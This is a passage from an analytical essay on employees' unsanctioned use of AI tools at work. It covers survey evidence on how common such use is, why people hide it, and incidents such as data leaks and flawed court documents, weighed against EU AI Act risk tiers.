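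The main assumption is that the two methods are independent, so that a use found in the logs is as likely as any other to turn up in the amnesty. Concealment breaks this assumption. Someone who hides a use from colleagues will probably leave fewer traces on the company network and also stay quiet during an amnesty, while someone with nothing to hide will tend to appear on both lists. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and because the calculation divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

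The following numbers, which are also made up, show how large the error can be:

| | Actual uses | In the logs | Declared | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open uses | 50 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Concealed uses | 75 | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| All uses | 125 | 30 | 40 | 12 |

The company sees the same 30, 40 and 12 as before and again estimates 100 uses, 42 of them unseen. There are actually 125, 67 of them unseen. Separate estimates for open and concealed uses would give the right total, because 20 × 25 / 10 = 50 and 10 × 15 / 2 = 75. The company can't sort uses by concealment directly, but it could make separate estimates for each department, or for private and company accounts, and add them up, which should remove some of the error.

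Calculations of this kind cannot detect uses that neither method could find. A ranking done on a personal phone by somebody who will never declare it adds nothing to any of the three numbers, so the result is the same whether there are five such uses or five hundred.

The estimate can also be too high. If one method mainly finds chatbots in the browser and the other mainly finds home-made scripts, their lists will hardly overlap, whatever the total is. With 4 shared uses instead of 12, the same formula would give 300. A company should therefore compare methods that could find the same uses.

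The estimate also depends on recognising when both methods have found the same use. If the network log contains "chatbot, HR department" and a declaration contains "ranked applicants for the warehouse job", somebody must decide whether these are the same use. Counting tools would be easier, because both methods can identify a tool by name, but an estimate of 100 tools would not show how many of them people use to rank applicants.

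Even with an accurate total, the high-risk share would be uncertain. As with a staff survey, the share will look too low if people conceal high-risk uses more often than other uses.

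## How common unsanctioned use is and what it is used for

Premise 3 is that some unsanctioned uses belong in a higher tier than their current one. How much this matters depends on what share of unsanctioned use is high-risk, which nobody appears to have measured. Pollsters have good figures for how many people use AI at work and rougher ones for how many do so without approval. There is only indirect evidence about unsanctioned use for high-risk tasks such as ranking applicants.

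### What employees told Melbourne and KPMG

The most detailed survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School. Its workplace findings come from a smaller group of about 32,000 workers.

The researchers asked employees "how often do you intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools?" Their headline figure of 58% regular users includes people who use AI only every few months. 31% used it weekly or daily, and 27% never did. Employees were supposed to leave out AI that works in the background, such as email filters, but voice assistants such as Siri counted, and 45% of AI users named one among their main tools. Regular use was much higher in emerging economies (72%) than in advanced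 ones (49%), so the global average describes neither group well.

Of the employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, and 18% paid for a public tool. People could choose several answers, and the first two figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of AI users must have used both free tools and their employer's. But a free tool isn't necessarily unapproved. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and nearly one in five didn't know whether it did.

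The survey's closest measure of unsanctioned use is a question about using AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Among AI users, 44% admitted doing this at some point, including 13% who said they did it rarely and 31% who did it at least sometimes. If the question went to everyone who ever used AI, which was 73% of employees, then about 32% of all employees (0.73 × 44%) had broken the rules, and about 23% had done so at least sometimes. The same answers can therefore be reported as "almost half of AI users" or "under a quarter of employees".

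This question also misses some unsanctioned use. More people had uploaded company information to a public AI tool (48%) than had knowingly broken a policy, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. A recruiter who uses AI to rank applicants without approval can't easily break an AI policy if her employer has never mentioned AI.

The researchers found that inappropriate use, such as uploading sensitive data, was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI. In that group, 67% reported it, compared with 56% where a policy guided generative AI use and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective, but these figures are weak evidence for that because they cover only people who use AI. Under a complete ban, every remaining user breaks the rule, so the rate of rule-breaking among users would be 100% even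 if the ban had stopped almost everyone from using AI.

Hiding AI use was more common than breaking the rules. Of the AI users, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI for their work, and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. Many of them may have used an approved tool and not wanted a colleague to know.

### AI use in the 2026 polls

The pollster Gallup has the best recent figures for the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of workers used AI in their jobs, 30% used it frequently and 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The threshold for counting as a user is again quite low. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (The Common Sense, 2026) lists the answer options for the previous quarter, when the headline figure was 50%. That figure included everyone who used AI at least a few times a year, while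 "frequently" meant a few times a week or more.

Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* describes a nationally representative Gallup sample of 23,068 employed adults from August 2025, of whom 45% used AI at least a few times a year. Use varied widely between jobs, and 76% of employees in technology used AI that often.

Gallup also asks employees whether their organisation has adopted AI. The share who said yes rose from 41% in February 2026 to 47% in the second quarter. As 52% used AI themselves, at least 5% must have been using it in organisations that, as far as they knew, had not adopted it. The true share is probably higher, because many people at organisations with AI never use it. But this isn't quite a measure of unsanctioned use, because a manager can let one person use a chatbot without the organisation adopting AI, and an employee of a company that has adopted AI can still use a private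 account.

The European figures look much lower. Yanatma (2026), citing Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that 15% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI for work in 2025. Across 33 European countries, the share ranged from 1.3% in Hungary to 35.4% in Norway. But that age group includes students, pensioners and people without jobs. Among people aged 25 to 64, the share was about a fifth, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* reports more than 50% for the same ages, which makes sense only as a share of people who use generative AI at all.

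### Why vendor surveys find more unapproved use

Surveys about unapproved AI mostly come from companies with something to sell. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (Human Resources Director, 2026) collects several, including one from Okta, which sells software for controlling access to company systems. The technology press covered two others. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures apparently from PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports figures that seem to come from the office-equipment company Ricoh.

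| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, via Semafor | US workers | Any AI use at work | 52% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI, in 47 countries | Ever using AI against policies or guidelines | 44% |
| Okta, via Human Resources Director | Workers | Using AI tools that the employer hasn't approved | 52% |
| Ricoh, via Hale | Workers | Using unapproved tools every month | About half |
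| PagerDuty, via Udinmwen | Office workers | Secretly using banned AI tools | About two-thirds |
| Resume Now, via Human Resources Director | 1,020 employees | Using personally sourced AI tools for work | 76% |

Unapproved AI use can't be more common than AI use overall, yet Resume Now's figure for it is higher than Gallup's for AI use of any kind. If Okta's respondents were like Gallup's, every worker who used AI would be using an unapproved tool. The vendors probably surveyed different kinds of people than Gallup did, though some people may hide their AI use from Gallup. Office workers use AI more than shop assistants and nurses do, and a survey about AI may attract people who are interested in it.

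The surveys also define "unapproved" differently. Resume Now, a career website, counted tools that people found themselves. But 52% of its respondents said their employer provided no AI tools, or only free public ones, so many of them could have been using a chatbot with their manager's permission. PagerDuty's figure for banned tools is higher than Okta's for unapproved ones, even though every banned tool is also unapproved. This suggests that the choice of respondents and the wording affect these results more than actual AI use at work does.

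Managers' estimates are even less precise. At 26 of the 27 Australian organisations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, participants said shadow AI was common. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it, and another admitted using it to prepare a technical report. The only organisation that reported none had blocked unapproved tools early. The block may have prevented such use or just moved it to personal phones.

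Older figures are mainly of historical interest. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 survey, which Canale and Soulis cite, 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. Many employers had little to offer them at the time, so the figure is a weak guide to how people treat a company chatbot now.

The Melbourne and KPMG answers are probably the best basis for an estimate, despite their age. They suggest that between a fifth and a third of employees had used AI against their employer's rules, with the higher figure including people who did so rarely. Gallup's figures show that AI use has grown since then, but more organisations also provide it, so unsanctioned use could have risen or fallen.

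### Shame, forgetting and the limits of asking

All these figures depend on people's willingness to admit what they do. According to the University of Chicago, about 60% of the students surveyed by Ling, Kale and Imas said they used AI themselves, but the students put use among their peers at 90%. Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%. He told Chicago Booth Review (*Why Students Lie About Using AI*, 2025) that he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops in class.

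The gap may come partly from how the question was worded. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students in the survey believed that the *average* student used AI. If 60% of students use it, the average student is a user, and every student could say so without anyone lying. The answers about frequency are harder to explain this way. Students most often put their own use at zero or one day a week, while their median answer for other students was four to five days.

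The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Many mentioned shame, or the fear of seeming unable to do the work. One thought that a small group of heavy users had led everyone else to overestimate how common AI use was. Students often overestimate how much their peers drink, too. The students' explanations make shame a plausible cause, but they can't establish how much of the gap it accounts for.

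Many employers, however, now want their staff to use AI, and Imas agreed with his interviewer that employees might therefore exaggerate their use. A recruiter whose company promotes its own chatbot could tell a pollster that she uses AI, or even overstate how much, without mentioning that she also uses a private account. Surveys could therefore overestimate overall AI use while underestimating unsanctioned use.

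Sehgal and colleagues compared reported AI use with recorded use. Among paid survey participants, 11% said directly that they had used AI to help complete a study. A list experiment, which hides individual answers, gave an estimate of 14%, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. For 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and agreed to share their histories, the records showed that 68% had used it for at least one study.

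About 63% of survey respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of respondents (0.63 × 68%) had used AI for a study, three times the estimate from the list experiment. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different people. Also, a single error by the software that classified the chats could wrongly count someone as a user. Still, the gap is large, and shame doesn't explain it well, because hiding individual answers hardly changed the result.

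Forgetting may explain more, because the 408 people had completed about 1,750 studies each on average and had used ChatGPT for only 1% of them. Someone who asked a chatbot about one question eighteen months ago might honestly answer no. Recruiters could also forget a single afternoon's ranking, and a more discreet questionnaire wouldn't help them remember it.

The gap is more extreme in academic publishing, where many journals require authors to disclose AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) analysed the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed it. Even if only one paper in twenty had involved AI, only about 2% of those papers would have disclosed it. AI use grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. Authors may have thought that polishing a few sentences with AI wasn't worth declaring,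 but an employee may think the same about using it to draw up a shortlist.

### The cost of admitting AI use

Employees do have some reason to keep quiet. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that using AI at work damages a person's reputation. Observers judged AI users more harshly than people who got help from a colleague or from other software, and often saw them as less competent and lazier, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*

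This penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with labels that randomly varied the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author, but a junior job title lowered both ratings. Nearly 98% of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. In an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, and the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

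Most of the Microsoft study's authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and benefits if people feel free to admit using them. They also can't tell how many reviewers noticed the label. But the study was large enough to detect a penalty like the one in the Chinese study. The two results are also consistent, since the Chinese reviewers who used AI themselves showed almost no bias.

Neither study tested what happens to people who admit using a forbidden tool. An engineer at Microsoft loses little by saying that AI helped with the code, but a recruiter who admits to pasting eighty CVs into a private account may face a disciplinary hearing, even if her colleagues are relaxed about AI.

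Visibility can also lead people to rely less on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations. An HR specialist would evaluate their work, and the best performers could win a better-paid job. When the specialist could see only their accuracy, the freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the specialist could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and their accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 76.4%. They knew the specialist had been told to consider only accuracy, so they were giving up some of their chance of more work to look less dependent on AI.

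They may have been right to worry. When Almog later asked some of the freelancers to evaluate each other, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The freelancers were using a tool their employer had given them, and they could hide their reliance on it only by relying on it less. An employee with a phone can also use AI on that phone, where the employer can't see it.

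Slight evidence from medicine suggests that people with high-risk tasks hide their AI use more than others do. Almog cites an experiment in which physicians thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. A doctor who expects that reaction has more reason to hide chatbot use than someone who uses one to write a newsletter. But nobody seems to have compared concealment across tasks in the same workplace, so we can't say how much to correct the figures.

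### What people use the tools for

Most AI use at work seems fairly ordinary. The Australian managers reported no safety-critical use, and Semafor's summary of the Gallup data lists writing, editing and research as the most common uses.

A survey that sorts AI use by type of activity can't show which uses are high-risk, because the high-risk tier depends on whom the output affects and how. "Research" could mean looking up a train time or looking into a job applicant. "Writing" includes drafting a rejection letter, and sometimes also the reasons for the rejection.

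Surveys of the data workers share with AI tools come slightly closer to identifying high-risk use. In the PagerDuty survey, 43% of office professionals had entered work correspondence into public AI tools, and about a third had shared customer or financial data. An Okta executive said that the confidential records workers shared with outside systems sometimes included employee data. Some high-risk uses, such as deciding on promotions, require employee data, but people also paste it into a chatbot to format a holiday rota.

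Logs of real conversations don't rely on users' memory, and they could show whether a user asked for a table or a ranking. But a chatbot company that sorted millions of conversations by topic wouldn't know whether an employer had approved the use, or whether anyone acted on the answer. Sehgal and colleagues could link chats to particular pieces of work only because people donated both sets of records. They still couldn't verify how people used the chatbot's output in their final submissions, and they usually didn't know whether a study allowed AI. They found 60 submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made, and the researchers running those studies had approved all 60.

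The same data show that a count of users can be misleading. Two-thirds of the people had used ChatGPT for a study at some point, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. High-risk use at work could be similarly concentrated. If one recruiter used AI to rank applicants every week and nineteen others tried it once, a survey would count twenty users, but the first recruiter would have ranked most of the affected applicants.

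People with important decisions to make are not all eager to hand them to AI. Almog cites research on hiring, radiology and pretrial courts in which professionals relied on AI recommendations less than they should have. However, their institutions had given them those systems. The finding may not apply to a recruiter who opens a chatbot on her own initiative, since she has already decided that she wants its help.

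### Estimating the high-risk share

One can at least break the missing number into parts. Let *h* be the share of unsanctioned users whose job includes a task on the high-risk list, such as hiring, marking exams or deciding on promotions. Let *a* be the share of those people who use an unapproved tool for the part that counts, such as scoring candidates rather than reformatting their CVs. The high-risk share of unsanctioned users is then

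*r* = *h* × *a*

If both are 10%, *r* is 1%, and if both are 30%, *r* is 9%. Neither pair comes from data, but both pairs seem possible. In the hypothetical company with 400 undeclared users, the register would include 71% of high-risk users in the first case and only about 22% in the second. We can't tell from the surveys so far which case is more typical.

A larger survey would help, but when a behaviour is rare, mistaken reports of it can still outnumber the true ones. Suppose 0.5% of all workers use unapproved AI for a high-risk task. A survey the size of Resume Now's would contain about five such people, and could easily contain two or nine by chance. Gallup's survey of 23,717 workers in early 2026 would contain about 119, enough for a decent estimate if everybody answers correctly. But if 1% of the other workers misread the question and ticked yes, they would add another 236 people,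 and the estimate would be 1.5% instead of 0.5%.

A survey would have to ask about specific tasks, such as scoring or ranking, because many people don't know when a task is regulated. Human Resources Director reports that SHRM, a professional association, found that 57% of HR professionals in US states with AI employment laws were unaware of those laws. Asking them whether they use AI for "high-risk purposes" would mostly test their legal knowledge. The survey would also have to ask which account people used and whether anyone had approved it.

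*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) used a questionnaire for freelancers that is a useful model. It had separate questions about what they thought a client's AI policy allowed and what they would do "in reality". The answers ranged from not using AI, to using it for minor parts of the work or key job functions, to automating the work. The separate questions distinguish the rule from the behaviour, and the range of answers gives some idea of how much the AI contributes. A recruiter who had a chatbot rank eighty CVs might still choose "minor parts", because the ranking took only twenty seconds.

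## What leaks and other incidents show about the tiers

Nobody has measured how much unsanctioned use is high-risk, but regulators, judges and companies have publicly documented some cases that went wrong. We can use these cases to test premise 4, that misclassified use is more often put in too low a tier than too high a one. For each case, we compare the tier implied by the chatbot's intended purpose with the tier that fits what the person did with it.

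The cases come from Australia, South Korea and the United States, so the EU's AI Act is only a point of comparison. The comparison works if we assume that each chatbot's provider had properly ruled out high-risk uses, which would keep the chatbots in the limited-risk tier despite paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft.

### Leaked code, homeowners' records and bank customers' data

The best-known early case is Samsung's. In spring 2023, the South Korean press reported that engineers in its semiconductor business had pasted source code into ChatGPT to fix and improve it, and that another employee had used it to write up a recorded meeting. The division had reportedly just allowed employees to use ChatGPT and warned them about confidential information. If so, they had permission to use the tool but not to give it this data.

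The next leak was more clearly unsanctioned. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, a temporary worker uploaded an Excel spreadsheet to ChatGPT in March 2025, although the authority hadn't authorised the tool. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and contained personal information about 2,031 people in a New South Wales housing programme, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. The authority found no evidence that anyone else had accessed or published the data. It announced the breach about seven months after the upload (GovTech Review, *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach*, 2025).

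In May 2026, CB Financial Services, the parent company of a Pennsylvania bank, reported a leak to the US securities regulator. The company wrote in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that someone had handled customer information, including names, social security numbers and dates of birth, with an "unauthorized artificial intelligence-based software application". The bank discovered the incident on 5 May. Two days later, the company decided that it was material, meaning important enough for investors to know about, because of the amount and sensitivity of the data, although it expected no material effect on its finances.

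The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this the first such filing to result from unauthorised AI use. The firm presumes an employee wanted to save time, but the company named neither the tool nor the task in its filing. The New South Wales authority named ChatGPT but didn't explain what the worker wanted from it. A risk tier depends on the task, but leaving it out makes sense, because people whose data has leaked mostly want to know what leaked and who has it.

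Leaks through public chatbots can involve authorized use as well as shadow AI. Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about a press report that the official had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. CISA said the official had permission for short-term, limited use. Grassley asked what the limits were and whether the official had kept to them.

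### The child protection report

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, investigated a case in which the task itself was dangerous. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes how a worker at the state's families department used ChatGPT to draft a report to help the Children's Court decide whether a young child needed protection. The child's parents faced charges over sexual offences. The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off.

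The report said that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later counted the same doll in the parents' favour, as evidence that they had provided "age-appropriate toys". OVIC concluded that the use of ChatGPT had led the report to downplay the risk to the child. About a week after the department submitted the report, one of its lawyers noticed the strange language, and the department replaced the report. The errors didn't change any decision by the department or the court.

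OVIC also found it more likely than not that the worker had entered names and other personal information into ChatGPT. The worker denied this, and nobody could check, because the department's logs recorded visits to the website but not the prompts.

The worker's colleagues knew much more about the ChatGPT use than the department did. They had known for three or four months, possibly longer, and the worker had shown some of them how to do it. The department later found that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Its chief information officer emailed them to ask for examples of safe and constructive use, and ten replied. Their examples included translation, an Outlook macro and "document writing", a label that could also describe drafting the court report.

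The department had no specific rule about generative AI at the time, but it told OVIC that the worker had breached several provisions of its general technology policy. Nobody had approved the use either, so it counts as unsanctioned, even though a worker could easily have missed those provisions.

### AI errors in court orders

In October 2025, two US federal judges explained how AI errors had got into their orders. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a securities case, without authorisation and without telling anyone. This broke both the law school's policy and the judge's own, which he had until then communicated only verbally.

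The court published the opinion on 30 June 2025, and the defendants' lawyers wrote to the judge, Neals, about three weeks later. Grassley (2025) summarised their complaints in a letter to him. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted court decisions that didn't contain the quoted words, and misstated how some cases had ended. Neals withdrew the opinion. He says it was an early draft that the court published by mistake before the usual checks.

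Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, gives a similar account of an order from 20 July 2025. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it by compiling public information from the case file. But Wingate doesn't say the clerk broke a rule, and the federal courts issued interim guidance on AI only on 31 July (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). The clerk's use may have been acceptable in those chambers, so this isn't a confirmed case of unsanctioned use.

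According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in the two orders also included misquoted state law and references to people who didn't appear in the case.

A later mistake in Congress was more embarrassing than dangerous. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an aide had pasted a chatbot's answer, including the time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. The aide's boss, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, said that most staff use such tools, so she evidently tolerated their use.

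The table leaves out the CISA and Congress cases, where the person had permission or the employer seems not to have minded.

| Case | Tool and task | Data | What the employer knew beforehand | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | ChatGPT, to fix code and write up a meeting | Source code and a meeting recording | That staff could use ChatGPT | Loss of control over trade secrets |
| NSW Reconstruction Authority, 2025 | ChatGPT, task not disclosed | Records of 2,031 people, some with health information | Not disclosed | Exposure of personal data, with no known misuse |
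| CB Financial Services, 2026 | Tool and task not disclosed | Customers' names, social security numbers and dates of birth | Not disclosed | Exposure of personal data |
| Victorian child protection, 2023 | ChatGPT, to draft a risk assessment for a court | Probably names and case details | Colleagues knew, but the department had almost no overview | An assessment that understated the risk to a child, and probable exposure of family data |
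| New Jersey federal court, 2025 | ChatGPT, for legal research | No confidential data | Nothing, according to the judge | A published opinion with false quotations |
| Mississippi federal court, 2025 | Perplexity, to help draft an order | Public case file | Not disclosed | A published order with factual errors |

### Which tiers were too low

The New Jersey opinion is the clearest example of the predicted error. ChatGPT's intended purpose would have put it in the limited-risk tier, but the intern's use belonged in the high-risk tier. Annex III of the AI Act includes AI used by a judicial authority or on its behalf to help research and interpret facts and the law, and the intern was using ChatGPT this way for a judge. A provider might argue that legal research is only preparatory and therefore exempt, but the Commission reads that exemption narrowly, and the false quotations ended up in the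 opinion itself.

The child protection report was arguably worse, but it is harder to place in the Act's annex, which has no entry for child protection. The nearest entries cover eligibility for essential public benefits and services, certain risk assessments by law enforcement, and AI that assists a judicial authority. A welfare department that asks a court to protect a child doesn't fit any of them well, because it isn't a police force and it appears before the court rather than working for it. A company could therefore argue that even software built to write these reports isn't high-risk.

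If that argument is right, declaring the use wouldn't have produced a higher tier under the Act. If the court relied on the report, a definition based on decisions, such as the one for US federal agencies, would cover it more easily. OVIC's commissioner, Sean Morrison, wrote that it was "difficult to imagine a higher-risk use case than child protection". The limited-risk tier was clearly too low, but the gap in the annex may have caused this as much as the missing declaration did.

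The right tier for the two leaks of personal data depends on the tasks involved, which nobody has disclosed. The limited-risk tier was high enough if the temporary worker in New South Wales asked ChatGPT to put addresses into a standard format. But if the worker asked it which homeowners qualified for help, that might count as assessing eligibility for public assistance, which is high-risk. At the bank, formatting a mailing list would be low-risk, but scoring customers' creditworthiness is on the Annex III list.

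| Case | Did the use lack approval? | Tier from the intended purpose | Tier from the actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Partly: the tool reportedly had approval, but this use of data didn't | Limited risk | Not high-risk |
| NSW Reconstruction Authority | Yes | Limited risk | Unknown |
| CB Financial Services | Yes | Unknown, because the tool is | Unknown |
| Victorian child protection | Yes, though no specific rule banned it | Limited risk | High by any ordinary standard, uncertain under Annex III |
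| New Jersey federal court | Yes | Limited risk | High-risk |
| Mississippi federal court | Unclear | Limited risk | Probably high-risk |

Two of the four clearly unsanctioned uses were therefore in too low a tier, and the other two can't be rated. This confirms premise 3, that some unsanctioned uses belong in a higher tier, and modestly supports premise 4. None of this evidence comes from the leaks.

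### Sensitive data in a harmless task

Writing up a meeting is about as routine as office work gets, and no sensible scheme would call it high-risk. But the recording may contain secrets worth a great deal to a competitor. The *data risk* of an AI use is the harm that can come from what somebody puts into the tool. Its *task risk* is the harm that can come from what people do with the output. Either can be high while the other is low:

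| | Little sensitive data goes in | Sensitive data goes in |
|---|---|---|
| **Low task risk** | An aide summarises an amendment | A Samsung employee writes up a confidential meeting |
| **High task risk** | An intern researches a court opinion | A child protection worker drafts a risk assessment |

Reducing one of these risks may not reduce the other. The child protection worker claimed to have removed names and identifying details before using ChatGPT. If that had been true, the family would have lost less privacy, though OVIC points out that people can sometimes be identified without their names. The report would still have praised the parents for the doll. Similarly, a recruiter who moves from a private account to her company's secure one protects the applicants' data, but the chatbot still ranks them the same way.

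Software that detects sensitive data leaving the company might well have flagged a spreadsheet with thousands of people's details. It would have been unlikely to flag the intern's questions because, according to Neals, the intern had no access to confidential case information. An employer that relies on such alerts to find unsanctioned use will tend to find the uses with high data risk, and may conclude that leaks are the main problem.

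### Do other laws already deal with leaks?

A defender of tier schemes can answer that the schemes were never meant to prevent leaks. The high-risk tier exists to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while data protection and confidentiality law covers what happens to information.

The documented leaks support this answer. The New South Wales authority reported its breach to the state's privacy commissioner under a 1998 law. For the Pennsylvania bank, Wilson Sonsini lists a federal rule on safeguarding customer data, state laws on notifying the people affected, and possible class actions. Public companies must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. All of this applies whatever the AI tool's risk tier. Regulators often see shadow AI in these terms too. Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees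 how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In *Managing Shadow AI’s Hidden Data Breach Risk*, he discusses the missing legal basis for processing, undefined retention periods and unprotected transfers abroad, but not the AI Act's tiers.

Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak of health records does concern the AI Act. But the Act leaves EU data protection law in force alongside it. If the risk of a leak were enough for a high tier, almost every chatbot would be high-risk, because people can paste personal data into any of them. Leaks therefore shouldn't count as tier errors unless the task was also high-risk.

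But data protection law can also cover the task, so the division of labour is less neat than the reply suggests. OVIC found that the Victorian department had breached two privacy principles, one on protecting information from disclosure and the other on keeping personal information accurate. The accuracy principle covered the misleading account of the child's risks, which was the worst part of the case, so OVIC could act on it without any risk tier.

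OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) goes further by treating an AI-generated opinion about a person as newly collected personal information, which has to be necessary and fair. In one hypothetical scenario, a teacher uses a chatbot to write to a pupil's parents, dislikes the tone and asks for another version. The new version changes both the tone and the opinion of the pupil. OVIC would find a privacy breach in this, although the teacher only wanted a better email. In the June 2026 update, OVIC also clarified what it expects when public bodies use generative AI in decisions, and it now advises them not to use public tools for assessments that may have consequences for individuals.

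Another of its scenarios shows how a privacy regulator can overlook what a chatbot was asked to do. A hiring manager gives a public chatbot the CVs, interview notes and references of five candidates, and asks for six paragraphs recommending Candidate A. The breaches OVIC lists all concern disclosure, security, storage abroad and retention. They would be the same if the manager had asked the chatbot to correct the spelling. A secure company account would probably prevent most of them, but the chatbot would still have written the case for hiring one person over four others.

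Privacy law is also of little use when no personal data leaks, as with the intern's legal research. Like a risk-tier scheme, it works poorly for undiscovered uses. The four-day deadline for public companies starts only once a company has found an incident and judged it material, so an upload that nobody notices never triggers the deadline.

### IBM's figures on shadow AI

The most prominent statistics on the cost of leaks come from a yearly study of data breaches that IBM publishes with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, 43% of the security incidents in the 2026 edition involved shadow AI, more than twice the share a year earlier, and the average cost of these breaches also rose. The study covered 602 organisations, across 16 countries and 17 industries, that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach of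 any kind cost $4.99 million, up 12% from the year before, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

The best-known figure for the extra cost of shadow AI comes from IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), which found that, among 600 organisations, a high level of shadow AI added $670,000 to the average breach. That is about 15% of that year's average of $4.44 million, given in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The $6 million figure in the 2026 edition, which is easy to confuse with the $670,000, is the average cost of breaches in which the *attackers* used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026).

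The 43% doesn't measure how likely shadow AI is to cause a breach, because the study includes only organisations that had one. Suppose 100 companies have an incident and 43 of the incidents involve shadow AI. If staff use unapproved AI at 1,000 companies, 4.3% of those companies had such an incident. If they use it at 10,000, the share is 0.43%. IBM's figure would be 43% in both cases. The figure may have risen since 2025 because shadow AI became more common, or because investigators became better at recognising it.

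The $670,000 figure also doesn't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Organisations with a lot of unapproved AI may have weaker security in general, which would make any breach more expensive. IBM also sells security products, but this is a smaller concern than the missing comparison.

The bigger problem for risk tiers is that IBM's figures measure costs to the breached organisation. A misleading risk assessment can seriously harm a child without costing the department anything that a breach study would measure. An employer that used IBM's figures to decide which AI uses to investigate first would look for leaks and could ignore a recruiter who uses AI to rank candidates.

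### Why known incidents can't give a rate

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, traces it to AI and tells others. Each of these is more likely for a leak than for a bad decision, because uploads can leave traces and the law often requires disclosure. Suppose unsanctioned AI causes 200 leaks and 200 bad decisions in a year, and 20% of the leaks but only 1% of the bad decisions become public. We would hear of 40 leaks and 2 bad decisions, so leaks would look twenty times as common.

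The bad decisions we know about were discovered because somebody had a reason to read the text closely. A lawyer in Victoria was preparing for a hearing, and the defendants' lawyers in New Jersey knew what their own clients had said. The mistakes were also obvious. If the congressional aide had deleted the time stamp and the words "Claude responded", hardly anyone would have noticed that a chatbot wrote the summary. Rejected job applicants usually get only a polite email, which would look the same whether a person or a chatbot had ranked them. That may be why none of the documented cases is about hiring.

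The Victorian department came closest to measuring a rate. After the incident, it reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, or about 13%. But it chose this unit because of the known incident, so the share elsewhere may be much lower. The signs, which included American spelling and overly positive language, were also unreliable, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a document showed ChatGPT use or just poor work. A worker who edited the output carefully would have left no signs. The department judged that none of the other documents was as harmful as the court report, and OVIC agreed after reading nine of them.

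Most institutions don't count even this much. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts knows of cases in which judges took action over suspected AI use in court filings, but doesn't systematically track them nationally. In Australia, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incidents, although shadow AI was common at 26 of the 27 organisations they studied. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if the managers had known of every incident and the 26 were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with major incidents at up to about 11% of such organisations.

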